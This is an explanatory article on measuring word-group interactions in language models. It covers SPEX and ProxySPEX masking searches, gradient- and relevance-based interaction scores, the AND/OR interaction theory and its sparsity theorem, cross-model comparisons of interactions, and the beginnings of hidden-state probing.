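Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm that searched for Möbius terms directly failed in practice because it amplified noise, even though a single Möbius term can represent an AND that needs many Fourier coefficients. Noise here includes all the tiny interactions that a sparse description leaves out. The Möbius term of a five-word group adds and subtracts 32 scores, so independent errors in those scores grow about 5.7-fold. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so errors tend to cancel. It also weights every context equally, and most contexts have about half the words present, whereas the Möbius term of a small group uses only text with almost every word masked.

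### Masks that make coefficients collide

Suppose a researcher only ever masks "never" and "fails" together. The researcher can then learn only the sum of the two words' coefficients. The coefficient of the pair similarly merges with the constant, because the number of masked words in the pair is always even (zero or two). This merging is known as aliasing in signal processing, and SPEX is designed to cause it.

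SPEX chooses its masks as if it were setting eight on/off switches. It connects each word to a random selection of the switches and leaves the word unmasked when an odd number of them are on. Eight switches have 256 settings, so the model runs on 256 masked inputs. A Fourier transform of the 256 scores gives 256 sums, or bins, and each coefficient of the full problem falls into exactly one bin.

For a 100-word text, each bin typically contains 2⁹² coefficients. If only a hundred or so coefficients are large across all the bins, many bins will contain just one large coefficient, and the value of each of those bins will be roughly the value of that coefficient. If all the coefficients were large, it would be hopeless to try to recover them this way.

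SPEX still has to find out which group the coefficient belongs to. It repeats the 256 runs with some chosen words reversed, so that each of these words appears where it was masked before and is masked where it appeared. Reversing them flips the sign of every coefficient whose group contains an odd number of the reversed words. If a bin changes from 2.0 to about −2.0 when SPEX reverses only "never", the group contains "never". Testing the words one at a time would identify the whole group, but a 1,000-word text would need 1,000 repeats.

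### Decoding the groups

Error-correcting codes reduce the number of repeats to about 55. Engineers designed these codes for noisy communication channels. The sender adds check bits to a message, each recording whether a chosen set of message bits contains an odd number of ones, and the receiver uses them to find and repair errors.

In SPEX, the "message" is a string of *n* bits that marks the members of the group, and each repeat supplies one check bit, which records whether the sign of the bin flipped. SPEX receives only the check bits, so it fills in the message with zeros, as if the group were empty, and the decoder treats every actual member as an error to correct. SPEX uses a BCH code (named after Bose, Chaudhuri and Hocquenghem) that corrects up to five errors, so it can identify groups of up to five words. Smaller coefficients in the same bin can corrupt some of the signs, and these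 mistakes count towards the five. A second decoder partly compensates by trying alternatives for the least certain signs.

The search uses three independent sets of switch connections. Once SPEX has decoded a group, it subtracts the group's coefficient from the matching bin in each set. This may leave another bin with only one large coefficient, which SPEX can then decode. SPEX repeats this until it finds no new groups. The recovered coefficients form a short formula that predicts the score for any mask.

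For a text of 974 to 1,992 words, this takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs, where 56 counts the 55 repeats and the original. For 93 to 215 words, it takes 31,488 runs. A text of 12 to 36 words needs 21,504, so for texts below 15 words, running every possible mask takes fewer runs. SPEX fixes all the masks in advance, so the runs can be done in parallel.

On a conference poster, Kang and colleagues show a fitted formula for "never fails to impress". "Never" has a coefficient of −0.45 and "fails" has −0.61, but the pair has +0.70, and "never", "fails" and "impress" together have +0.97. If each term counts only when all its words are present, the formula's seven terms add up to +0.44 for the whole phrase and −0.25 with "never" masked. This matches the model's switch from positive to negative.

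### How well SPEX predicts the model

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. For sentiment analysis, they used 160 film reviews and DistilBERT, a small encoder model, with words as inputs. The other two tasks used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. HotpotQA requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and its inputs were sentences. DROP requires counting, adding or sorting facts from a passage, and its inputs were words. For both, the score was how likely the model was to generate its original answer with some inputs masked.

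The researchers measured faithfulness as *R*², the share of variation in the model's scores that a formula predicts on 10,000 new random masks. A value of 1 means the formula predicts the scores perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average. The single-input methods in the table, LIME and the Banzhaf value, fit a separate weight for each input and ignore interactions. The last column shows the best interaction index they could run.

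| Task and length | SPEX | Best single-input method | Best interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | – |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
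| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

On short inputs, SPEX performs about as well as the indices that list every group. Unlike them, it still works on long inputs, where its *R*² is usually about 0.1 higher than that of the single-input methods. Shapley values do very badly, with an *R*² of −17 for the longest reviews, because they divide up the score of the full text and are not designed to predict the scores of masked versions.

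For the longest reviews, the formula had about 82 coefficients on average, far fewer than the number of words. This supports the sparsity assumption but doesn't show that only 82 coefficients matter, since the formula leaves 29% of the variation unexplained. Because random masks remove about half the words, *R*² mostly measures how well the formula predicts the model's response to garbled text.

A comparison with human labels avoids part of this problem. HotpotQA marks the sentences that a person needs to answer each question. For example, one question asks what day a magazine comes out, and describes the magazine only as one that nominated the actor George Rainsford for an award. One sentence links him to the TV Choice Awards and another gives the day *TV Choice* goes on sale. Among the ten strongest interactions for each question, SPEX recovered 6 to 9 percentage points more of the labelled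 sentences than three-way Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf. In one 128-sentence prompt, the strongest three-sentence interaction it found was among the three labelled sentences.

### The trolley that is heading away

The clearest demonstration of SPEX uses a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading *away* from the five people on the track, and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. The statement "You should not pull the lever" is obviously true in this case, but GPT-4o mini answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

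SHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, attributed the error most strongly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a strong negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model has overfitted to the original dilemma, in which these words usually appear together.

*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewording the prompt. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. This is better evidence than the masking scores because the reworded prompts are ordinary English. But it doesn't show that all four words are necessary. "Pulling" and "lever" might have been enough, and the article reports no test of those two alone.

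The same wrong answer can also come from different groups. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was right only 11.8% of the time, and its strong interactions included "you haven't yet" in the sentence about stretching. Removing that sentence raised the model's accuracy to 20.8%, although a person would see the sentence as one more reason not to pull the lever.

### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs are practical for DistilBERT but take a lot of compute for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number about tenfold by using a second regularity, called hierarchy. When a group of inputs has one of the largest Fourier coefficients, the smaller groups made by removing one input usually do too. In the coefficients that SPEX had found for film reviews and captioned images, this was true more than 80% of the time on average.

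Part of the hierarchy comes from the Fourier transform itself. A pure AND of three words has no Möbius terms for smaller groups, but its eight Fourier coefficients are all equally large, so it would score 100% on this test. The result doesn't show that parts of a phrase have AND effects of their own. The hierarchy still makes large groups easier to find, because their subsets tend to have large coefficients too.

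ProxySPEX finds these traces with decision trees. A decision tree checks whether one word is masked, such as "green", then another, such as "hand", until it reaches an endpoint with a predicted score. Gradient boosting fits hundreds or thousands of these trees in sequence, each to the errors left by the earlier ones. The algorithm runs the language model on randomly masked versions of the prompt and fits the trees to its outputs. The trees then serve as a proxy for the model, and running them takes less compute.

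The interactions can be read off a tree exactly, starting at the endpoints. Where the tree splits on a word, the algorithm takes the coefficients from the "masked" branch and the "present" branch. Half their sum is the coefficient of the group without that word, and half their difference (masked minus present) is the coefficient of the group with it. For a tree that reproduces the "green hand" scores:

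| Branch | Endpoint scores ("hand" masked, present) | Constant | "hand" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "green" masked | −6, −5.5 | −5.75 | −0.25 |
| "green" present | −5, 1 | −2 | −3 |

Half the difference in the last column is (−0.25 + 3)/2 = 1.375, the same pair coefficient as before. The algorithm adds up the coefficients from all the trees and keeps the largest ones. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve faithfulness on the two tasks tested.

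For an input of *n* words, Butler and colleagues used 2 to 8 times *n* log₂ *n* masks, or 4,096 to 16,384 for 256 words. ProxySPEX reconstructed the outputs about 15% to 25% more faithfully than LASSO, a linear regression without interactions. Fitting the trees takes time, so the tenfold reduction in runs cut total time threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, which matches images with text.

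In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) point out that the interactions describe the trees rather than the language model. Their method, ProxySHAP, extracts interactions from deep trees much faster and can also estimate a correction from the difference between the trees and the model. It had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. However, the correction becomes very noisy as inputs get longer and groups get larger, and they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. For long prompts, accuracy therefore depends on how well the trees fit the model.

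**Attention heads as inputs.** The same algorithm works on anything a researcher can switch off. Butler and colleagues applied it to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each of three groups of layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), with 96 heads per group, they set the outputs of randomly selected heads to zero and measured accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. Each group needed 5,000 selections, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU.

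They then used the fitted formula to choose which heads to keep. On the remaining questions, the pruned models were more accurate than models whose heads were chosen with LASSO or by taking the best of 5,000 random selections. Heads in the early layers contributed mostly independently, but interactions accounted for much more of the effect in later layers, especially among heads in the same layer.

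Some of this same-layer interaction may come from how the researchers removed heads. They scaled up the rest of the layer to compensate, so each head's effect depended on how many others remained. They did the same in the early layers and found little interaction there, so the scaling alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Groups that these searches would miss

SPEX relies on sparsity. If hundreds of groups each have a small effect, most bins contain several sizeable coefficients, and the decoder can't get clear signs from them. Weak sparsity may be one reason for SPEX's small advantage on long DROP passages, although the study doesn't isolate the cause.

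It can also describe groups of more than five words incorrectly. A six-word AND worth 1 has 64 coefficients, and SPEX could at best recover the 63 that belong to smaller groups. Converting those back into Möbius terms would give the full group a value of 0 instead of 1, and each of its six five-word subsets 0.5 instead of 0.

ProxySPEX has no fixed limit of five, but its trees need a first word that reduces error on its own. A tree usually splits on the word that reduces its error most, then does the same within each branch. This works well if one word has some effect and each further word adds to it, but badly if the score depends only on whether the number of words present is odd or even, because then no single word helps until the tree has split on all the others. Butler and colleagues built an artificial example from ten random five-word groups of this kind, and the trees performed poorly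 on it. Ordinary phrases probably rarely behave this way, since masking a second word would have to undo the effect of masking the first.

Long fixed expressions are a more realistic problem. Suppose a model recognizes a ten-word quotation only when all ten words are present. On average, one random mask in 1,024 keeps all ten, so 4,096 runs would include about four such cases. The full quotation could determine the answer to the real prompt and still have almost no effect on *R*². A high *R*² is therefore weak evidence that a search has found everything important in the original text.

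### Gradients and relevance propagation

Masking methods need no access to the model's internals, but a researcher who has access can also use derivatives, which measure how the output changes when an input changes slightly. The cross-derivative for two inputs measures how the effect of one changes as the other changes, and it is zero everywhere if the two effects simply add up.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, turned this into a score called Integrated Hessians. They started from integrated gradients, which credits each input by adding up its derivative along a straight path from a baseline *x*′ to the real input *x*. This credit is itself a function of the inputs, so they applied the method to it a second time. For two different inputs *i* and *j*, the result is:

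Γ(*i*, *j*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)(*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ) ∫∫ *αβ* · ∂²*f*/∂*x*ᵢ∂*x*ⱼ d*α* d*β*

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, with the cross-derivative taken at the point *x*′ + *αβ*(*x* − *x*′).

DistilBERT classified "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler convolutional network classified the sentence as negative with 97.6% confidence. Its interactions were mostly negative, including those between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad", which helps explain the error.

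The cross-derivative can't detect interactions in networks built only from weighted sums and ReLU functions. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its output consists of flat pieces joined at creases. The slope is constant on each piece, which makes every second derivative zero there, and the derivative does not exist at the creases. The toy AND from earlier, max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), has an interaction of 1, but its cross-derivative is zero wherever it is defined. Attention multiplies quantities, so a transformer with ReLU still has some non-zero cross-derivatives, but they miss the interactions that the creases create.

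Janizek and colleagues solve this by replacing ReLU with SoftPlus, (1/*β*) log(1 + e^(*βx*)), a rounded version of ReLU in which *β* sets how sharp the bend is. The network needs no retraining. The resulting scores still differ from Möbius terms. For the toy AND with a very sharp SoftPlus, the interaction score approaches 0.17 in each direction, or about 0.35 in total. The other 0.65 goes to the individual scores of *a* and *b*, although neither has any effect alone. Baniecki and colleagues describe this as interactions leaking into individual effects.

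Integrated Hessians measures only pairwise interactions, but it avoids running the model separately for each pair. In a test with 500 inputs, Janizek and colleagues estimated that even roughly sampling the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 examples. Computing second derivatives still becomes slow for long texts. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which uses them to score single tokens, needed 1,230 seconds for 1,000 texts of 2,048 tokens. Splitting the texts into overlapping windows reduced this to 690 seconds, but a measure of attribution quality fell from 0.58 to 0.54.

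**Metagame**, a method by Baniecki and colleagues (2026), measures how one word changes another's attribution. It can use any attribution method that works on masked inputs. For language models, they combined it with AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. AttnLRP starts with an output token's score and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each step among the values that produced it, until every input token has a share. The combined method, Meta-AttnLRP, repeats this with different tokens masked and computes the Shapley value of one token's influence on another token's share.

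Meta-AttnLRP was applied to Gemma 3, a family of Google models, with scores averaged over up to 100 generated tokens. One prompt asks whether a recipe with olive oil, lemon and "honey butter" suits a vegan guest. AttnLRP alone ranked "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" highest, while Meta-AttnLRP highlighted the pairs "is"–"vegan" and "honey"–"butter". Neither pair links "vegan" to "honey" or "butter", the ingredients that make the recipe unsuitable. In a radiology report, the presence of "embolism" raised the attribution of "pulmonary", but "pulmonary" lowered that of "embolism", a difference that a symmetric score would not show.

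To compare the two methods, Baniecki and colleagues labelled two to four interacting pairs in each of 21 prompts, including "false positive" and "not bad". They ranked all token pairs and measured recall, the share of labelled pairs ranked above a cut-off, for cut-offs up to the top 15%. Meta-AttnLRP had higher recall than a baseline that ranked pairs by the sum of their two AttnLRP scores. That baseline is easy to beat because the sum is small whenever a positive and a negative score cancel. The researchers call the language results a qualitative showcase and say that a rigorous comparison would need tests of faithfulness.

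AttnLRP passes through every layer, but it produces only one score per input token, and Meta-AttnLRP produces one per pair of tokens. In the radiology prompt, one of the highlighted pairs was "class" and "ify", the two pieces of "classify". As with "green hand", the score is consistent with the model merging the pieces in early layers or combining them in late ones. SPEX uses even less information, since it ran on GPT-4o mini without access to any hidden states. Butler and colleagues describe finding the combinations that matter as a precursor to studying how a model computes with them. For "classify", studying the computation means examining the hidden states at "ify".

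## Can a few token groups explain a whole prediction?

*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026), from Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argues that a short list of word groups reproduces a model's score for every masked version of an input. It concludes that these groups can be regarded as the model's "primitive inference patterns". If this is right, masking alone can reveal the units a model reasons with, without any need to examine its hidden states.

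### AND and OR interactions

The list contains two kinds of interaction. An AND interaction is a Möbius term, which contributes to the score only when every word in the group is visible. An OR interaction contributes when at least one of the words is visible. Chen and colleagues illustrate the OR case with the review "This movie is boring and disappointing". Either adjective alone signals a negative review, so the second adds nothing.

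AND terms can describe this redundancy too, but they need three numbers where OR needs one. Suppose that seeing either adjective, or both, is worth 1:

| Words visible | Score | As one OR term | As AND terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "boring" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "disappointing" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 |

The AND term for the pair is −1 because the two single-word terms would otherwise count the same effect twice. An OR of three words needs seven AND terms, and an OR of ten needs 1,023. Likewise, a pure AND of two words needs three OR terms (1, 1 and −1).

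OR terms come from the same arithmetic as AND terms, but it starts from the full input and takes words away:

OR(*S*) = −Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*R*|) *v*(*N* without *R*), summed over all subsets *R* of *S*

For the two adjectives, this gives 1 + 1 − 1 − 0 = 1. A one-word term of either type contributes exactly when that word is visible, but the two formulas can give it different values. The AND term for "boring" is 1, but its OR term is 0 because removing the word from the full review changes nothing.

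### Choosing the split

A real model's score presumably mixes both kinds of effect, so someone has to decide how much of it to explain with each. Chen and colleagues write the score of every masked input *T* as a sum of two parts:

AND part = 0.5 *v*(*T*) + γ(*T*)

OR part = 0.5 *v*(*T*) − γ(*T*)

The γ values cancel in the sum, so any choice of them reproduces the score exactly. The group calls this universal matching. Ten words have 1,024 γ values. An optimizer sets them to minimize the sum of the absolute sizes of all the AND and OR interactions, which favours a short list with few large entries. In the film example, this sum is 3 with everything in the AND part, 2 with an even split, and 1 with everything in the OR part, so the optimizer selects the single OR. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* uses the same method to study how models react to changes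 in a prompt, and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) uses it to study fine-tuning.

Often there is no single best split. Take the invented scores for "not good" from earlier, where "not" alone scores −1, "good" alone scores 2 and the pair scores −3. Both of these lists reproduce all the scores:

| Term | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | −1 | −3 |
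| "good" | 2 | 0 |
| "not" AND "good" | −4 | −2 |
| "not" OR "good" | 0 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute sizes | 7 | 7 |

In list A, "good" has a positive effect and "not" reverses it. In list B, "good" has no effect by itself, and the two words share a redundant positive effect. Both lists, and every mixture of them, minimize the objective equally well.

Chen and colleagues found that this kind of ambiguity is severe in practice. They ran the procedure twice on the same BERT models and film-review sentences, with different random starting values for γ, and compared the 100 strongest interactions of each type. In BERT-base, the two runs shared only 10.9% of the AND interactions and 16.2% of the OR interactions. In BERT-large, the figures were 17.8% and 20.9%. Ten input words form 1,023 possible groups, so two random selections of 100 would overlap by about 10%. Many of the 100 are probably tiny terms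 whose ranking means little, but in one example sentence even the top five differed between runs.

They attribute the differences to separate local minima with similar losses. But the loss is a sum of absolute values of linear expressions, so it is convex and every local minimum is global. The runs must have either reached tied solutions, as in the table, or stopped early.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to extract interactions from several models at once. For each group of words, the main part of the new loss penalizes only the largest effect among the models. Once one model has a strong interaction, the others can have it too with little added penalty. In one example sentence, this raised the number of interactions shared by BERT-base and BERT-large from 16 to 25 out of 50. Chen and colleagues regard shared interactions as more faithful, because a pattern found in only one model may be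 overfitted. But the loss favors shared interactions, so the increase isn't independent evidence that the models work alike.

### The sparsity theorem

The group also has a mathematical argument that the list should be short. It comes from Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, and it concerns AND interactions only. Let *u*(*m*) be the average rise in the score, compared with the fully masked input, when *m* of the *n* words are visible. The theorem has three conditions:

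- Bounded order: no interaction involves more than *M* words, where *M* is smaller than *n*.
- Monotonicity: *u*(*m*) never falls as *m* increases.
- A polynomial lower bound: for any *m*′ ≤ *m*, *u*(*m*′) ≥ (*m*′/*m*)^*p* *u*(*m*), for some positive constant *p*.

The last condition keeps the score from falling too far when words are hidden. An input with half its words visible must keep at least half of the average rise if *p* is 1, and at least 35% if *p* is 1.5.

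The proof works with totals. Let *A*(*k*) be the sum of all the interactions among exactly *k* words. When *m* words are visible, a given group of *k* is complete in a fraction C(*m*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*) of cases, so

*u*(*m*) = Σ *A*(*k*) C(*m*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), summed over *k* from 1 to *M*

The second and third conditions keep *u*(*m*) between 0 and *m*^*p* *u*(1), which limits how large the totals can be. To get from a total to a number of interactions, Ren and colleagues count only those of at least some size τ, and divide:

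number of salient *k*-word interactions ≤ |*A*(*k*)| / (τ |η(*k*)|)

Here η(*k*) is the share of the effects that remains after positive and negative ones cancel. If 100 groups each contribute +1 and 99 each contribute −1, the total is 1 and η is 1/199. The resulting limit grows roughly as *n*^(*p* + δ), where δ is a correction term. The number of possible groups grows much faster.

The three conditions alone do not guarantee a short list of interactions, because the correction term δ can be large. Suppose a ten-word input contains nine redundant words, and the score rises by 1 if any of them is present. With *M* = 9 and *p* = 1, this function satisfies all three conditions: *u* is 0 with no words, 0.9 with one and 1 with two or more. Yet it has 511 AND interactions, all of size 1. The theorem still holds because δ grows when interactions of different orders cancel one another. Ren and colleagues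 discuss large ORs as an exception, and suggest treating such an OR as one concept and removing it before looking for AND interactions.

Researchers tested the theorem on 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a dataset of Wikipedia paragraphs. They had three models predict the next word and masked ten meaningful words in each sentence. An interaction counted as salient if it was at least 5% as large as the strongest one.

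| Model | Sentences with a monotonic average | Salient interactions in those sentences | Salient interactions in the others | Average theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29 | 43 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 51 | 80 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30 | 66 | 184 |

The limit allows 18% to 29% of the 1,024 possible groups to be salient. The actual lists are several times shorter, and they are short even for sentences that break the monotonicity condition. The theorem therefore explains only part of the sparsity the researchers observed. They also set *M* to 9 for this comparison, so the bounded-order condition excluded only the group of all ten words.

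### Do the conditions hold for negation?

Negation is a hard case for the theorem because it makes a word's effect depend on other words and sometimes reverses that effect.

Bounded order is the most plausible condition. The meaning of "not good" depends on an interaction between two words, and that of "never fails to impress" on an interaction among about three. Each further negation that reverses the whole meaning adds one more word to the interaction, but ordinary sentences rarely contain more than two or three such negations. The condition clearly fails for tasks such as deciding whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones, where every digit can reverse the answer. Ren and colleagues trained a small network on this task with ten digits and measured *p* at about 10 to 20, compared with about 0.9 to 1.5 for the language models.

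Monotonicity is a less safe assumption. In the invented scores for "not very good", the full phrase is mildly negative, so the verdict to explain is "negative". The score for that verdict averages 0 with no words visible, −0.33 with one, 0.33 with two and 1 with all three. The average falls at first because "good" on its own is positive. The lower bound then fails for every value of *p*, because the bound is positive and the one-word average is −0.33.

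Ren and colleagues reply that the condition concerns an average over all groups of the same size, which is much steadier than any single masked input. This is a good defence for a long text in which most words support the answer, but it doesn't help with a review full of praise that one "not" overturns. A random selection of that review's words will usually suggest the wrong verdict until most of the text is visible.

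The high percentages in the table aren't conclusive, because the test largely avoided negation. The ten masked words could not include stop words, which are very common words on a standard list from the NLTK software library. That list contains "not", "no" and "nor", so these words were never masked. The researchers also discarded sentences where revealing the ten words raised the score by less than a set amount (1 to 3 in log-odds, depending on the model), which removed the inputs where a steady rise was least likely.

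Zhang and colleagues have since replaced the three conditions with two. They keep monotonicity and add smoothness, which limits how abruptly the average can bend as more words appear. The new version covers AND and OR interactions together and has no explicit limit on order. Its bound still depends on how much the effects cancel, which they could not derive. They measured it instead and found that the uncancelled share was above 0.1 for 96.6% of language-model inputs. But that measurement requires the list of interactions whose length the theorem is meant to predict. The new conditions also don't cover "not very good", which still breaks monotonicity.

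### How short the lists are in practice

The measurements are stronger evidence than the theorem. Zhang and colleagues tested ten language models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Phi families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 100 sentences about subjects such as trade and public health. They chose ten words or phrases to mask in each sentence. Across these models and several vision models, the average number of salient interactions ranged from 10 to 79, out of about 2,000 possible. The 100 strongest predicted the scores of all the masked inputs with an *R*² of 0.997.

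Algebra guarantees an exact match only with the full list, so it doesn't guarantee this result. If the 1,024 scores were random noise, the 100 largest Fourier coefficients would capture only about 43% of their variation. The scores of trained models evidently have a simpler structure, and Kang and colleagues, a separate group, reached a similar conclusion with SPEX. But they described that structure with Fourier coefficients, so its simplicity doesn't show that AND and OR are the right terms for it.

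Three choices also make the lists look shorter or more accurate than they would otherwise be.

**Noise allowance.** The optimizer may adjust each score slightly to keep small fluctuations from appearing as large, meaningless interactions. Chen and colleagues allow adjustments of up to 2% of the difference between the full and fully masked scores, and Ren and colleagues allow up to 4%. The interaction for a ten-word group is calculated by adding and subtracting 1,024 scores, so a 4% adjustment to each could change it by up to 41 times that difference. The allowance is a reasonable defence against noise, but Ren and colleagues used it when they showed that high-order interactions are close to zero, so that finding partly reflects their procedure.

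The threshold for salience depends on the strongest effect, which is often that of a single word. Shen and colleagues found that when OPT-1.3B completed "uniform motion in a straight" with "line", the word "straight" had an effect of 9.65. The next "concept" on their list, "laws" with "straight", had an effect of 0.62. With a 5% threshold, any effect below 0.48 would count as negligible in this sentence, although an effect of that size multiplies the odds of a word by 1.6. The group also counts single words as interactions of order one, so a short list of interactions may contain few in which words act together.

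A 100-word prompt has 4,950 pairs of words, and ten selected words form only 45 of them. The other 90 words stay visible, and their contribution becomes part of the background. Chen and colleagues say that in this setting their explanation covers only the selected words. When they used every token of 15-token reviews as an input, the salient interactions still matched BERT-base's scores well. For longer inputs, the best evidence comes from SPEX, whose *R*² fell as the reviews got longer. The two methods differ in other ways too, but the drop suggests that an *R*² of 0.997 for ten words may not hold for a whole prompt.

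### Do different models share interactions?

If interactions are real units of inference, we might expect independently trained models to learn the same ones. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* on about 15 open models, including BERT-large, LLaMA-7B, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B. They used 20 prompts from a set of financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia.

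For each pair of models, the researchers chose a next token that both models ranked highly. They then sampled ten meaningful words from the prompt, ran both models on all 1,024 masked versions, and extracted each model's AND and OR interactions. Each prompt typically gave 50 to 150 salient interactions. For example, "strong" AND "spatial" added 0.87 to the log-odds of "variation". An interaction counted as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign.

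Most interactions were not shared. On average, two models had between 2 and 22 of the 80 interactions listed for each in common, depending on the pair. Two random lists of 80 would have one or two in common with the same sign, so the lower end of the range is close to chance and the upper end is far above it.

The shared interactions were stronger on average, involved fewer words, and were mostly positive. The effects of the unshared interactions largely cancelled out, and Lou and colleagues interpret these interactions as noise specific to one model.

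They also calculated how much of the score the shared interactions explain:

shared fraction = |sum of shared effects| / (|sum of shared effects| + |sum of unshared effects|)

Among the more advanced models, this fraction was between 61% and 77%. It was lower for pairs that included older or weaker models such as BERT-large and Falcon-7B. The fraction was also high between models from different families, including Qwen, LLaMA, Gemma and GLM, so a common design or ancestry probably doesn't fully explain it. Lou and colleagues suggest that advanced models may be converging on a common set of interactions.

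The fraction is easy to misread because it adds up the effects before taking absolute values. Suppose the shared interactions add up to +3, while the unshared ones are +10 and −9. The shared fraction is then 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, although the shared interactions account for only 3 of the 22 units of total absolute effect. Two models could therefore score 61% to 77% while using mostly different interactions, if the differences cancel in the full prompt. Masking a few words would stop them from cancelling.

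More seriously, the study has no baseline for a single model. Lou and colleagues split each model's score separately, using the same sparsity loss that gave Chen and colleagues such different lists for the same BERT model. Some of the 58 to 78 unshared interactions may therefore come from ties between splits rather than from differences between models. Running the extraction twice on each model would show how many, but Lou and colleagues report no such test. Without it, the models may be more alike than the counts suggest, and the "noise specific to one model" may be noise from the method.

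The finding that simple interactions are shared more often is easier to trust. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in other pairs of models, and so did Zhang and colleagues. But an effect of one or two words is less sensitive to small errors in the scores than an effect of eight, so it would reappear more often even if the models were equally similar for effects of every size. Choosing a token that both models rank highly also makes agreement more likely, since both probably rely on the same obvious clues in the prompt.

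Lou and colleagues call their results preliminary. They studied single next-token predictions, and cost ruled out larger models and closed ones.

### From a matching list to the model's own units

The group infers "primitive inference patterns" from three observations: the list of interactions matches the model's scores, it is short, and parts of it recur across inputs and models. Universal matching doesn't support this inference, since it holds equally for an untrained network. The inference rests mainly on sparsity, which is a real regularity in how trained models respond to masking. The evidence for recurrence in text is weaker. Shen and colleagues compared sentences with nearly the same content, such as two definitions of diabetes, and measured the similarity of their interactions on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.57 for the top five interactions and 0.42 for the top 30.

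None of this connects an interaction to anything inside the model, because the shortest description of a function need not match the steps by which a network computes it. For example, one network might compute the score for "boring" and "disappointing" with a single unit that detects either word. Another might have a unit for each word and a third unit that subtracts the overlap. Both networks give the same four scores, so the procedure assigns each of them one OR interaction, even though the second network computes the three AND terms.

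The researchers acknowledge much of this. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023), an early paper by the group, notes that no theory guarantees that a salient group of words represents a meaningful concept. Chen and colleagues concede that universal matching does not guarantee faithfulness and that there is no standard way to find the true split.

Zhang and colleagues say that the whole network encodes an interaction, so one shouldn't expect to find it in particular neurons. They see this as an advantage, because they argue that interactions transfer between models while individual neurons do not. They also accept that AND and OR are only one possible way to represent what a network does, and they call the resulting explanation an "analytical lens" that is "not fully equivalent" to the network's true function.

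That is a defensible position, but it is weaker than the claim that interactions are the model's primitives. A summary of how the model responds to masking can be accurate and useful for finding errors even if the model never forms the groups listed in the summary. Zhang and colleagues also say that interactions in language can be "roughly interpreted as phrases" that the network has learned. Some examples fit this description, such as "Newton's" with "laws", but one of the AND interactions that Lou and colleagues display joins "virtually" and "virginia" and supports the token "min". Whether the model treats either pair as a phrase depends on what its hidden states contain after it has read both words.

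## Reading whole words and names from hidden states

The hidden state at "ify" in "classify" could stand for the whole word or only for its last piece. Two influential studies from 2024 investigated this, mainly in Llama-2-7B. Kaplan and colleagues tried to read whole words from the hidden state at a word's last token. Feucht and colleagues looked for the separate pieces in the same hidden states and found that the pieces had become hard to read. Both groups took their results as evidence that the model has an internal vocabulary larger than its tokenizer's. Later studies have repeated parts of this work on newer models.

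### Probes, the logit lens and Patchscopes

A hidden state in Llama-2-7B is a list of 4,096 numbers, and researchers have several ways of turning it into something readable.

A linear **probe** is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. It can miss information that a weighted sum cannot extract.

The **logit lens** needs no training. It normally multiplies a hidden state from a middle layer by the model's output matrix, as if that layer were the last, to see which token the model would predict next. To read the current word instead, Kaplan and colleagues took the dot product of the hidden state with the input embedding of each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and chose the token with the highest score. This method can only return words that have a token of their own.

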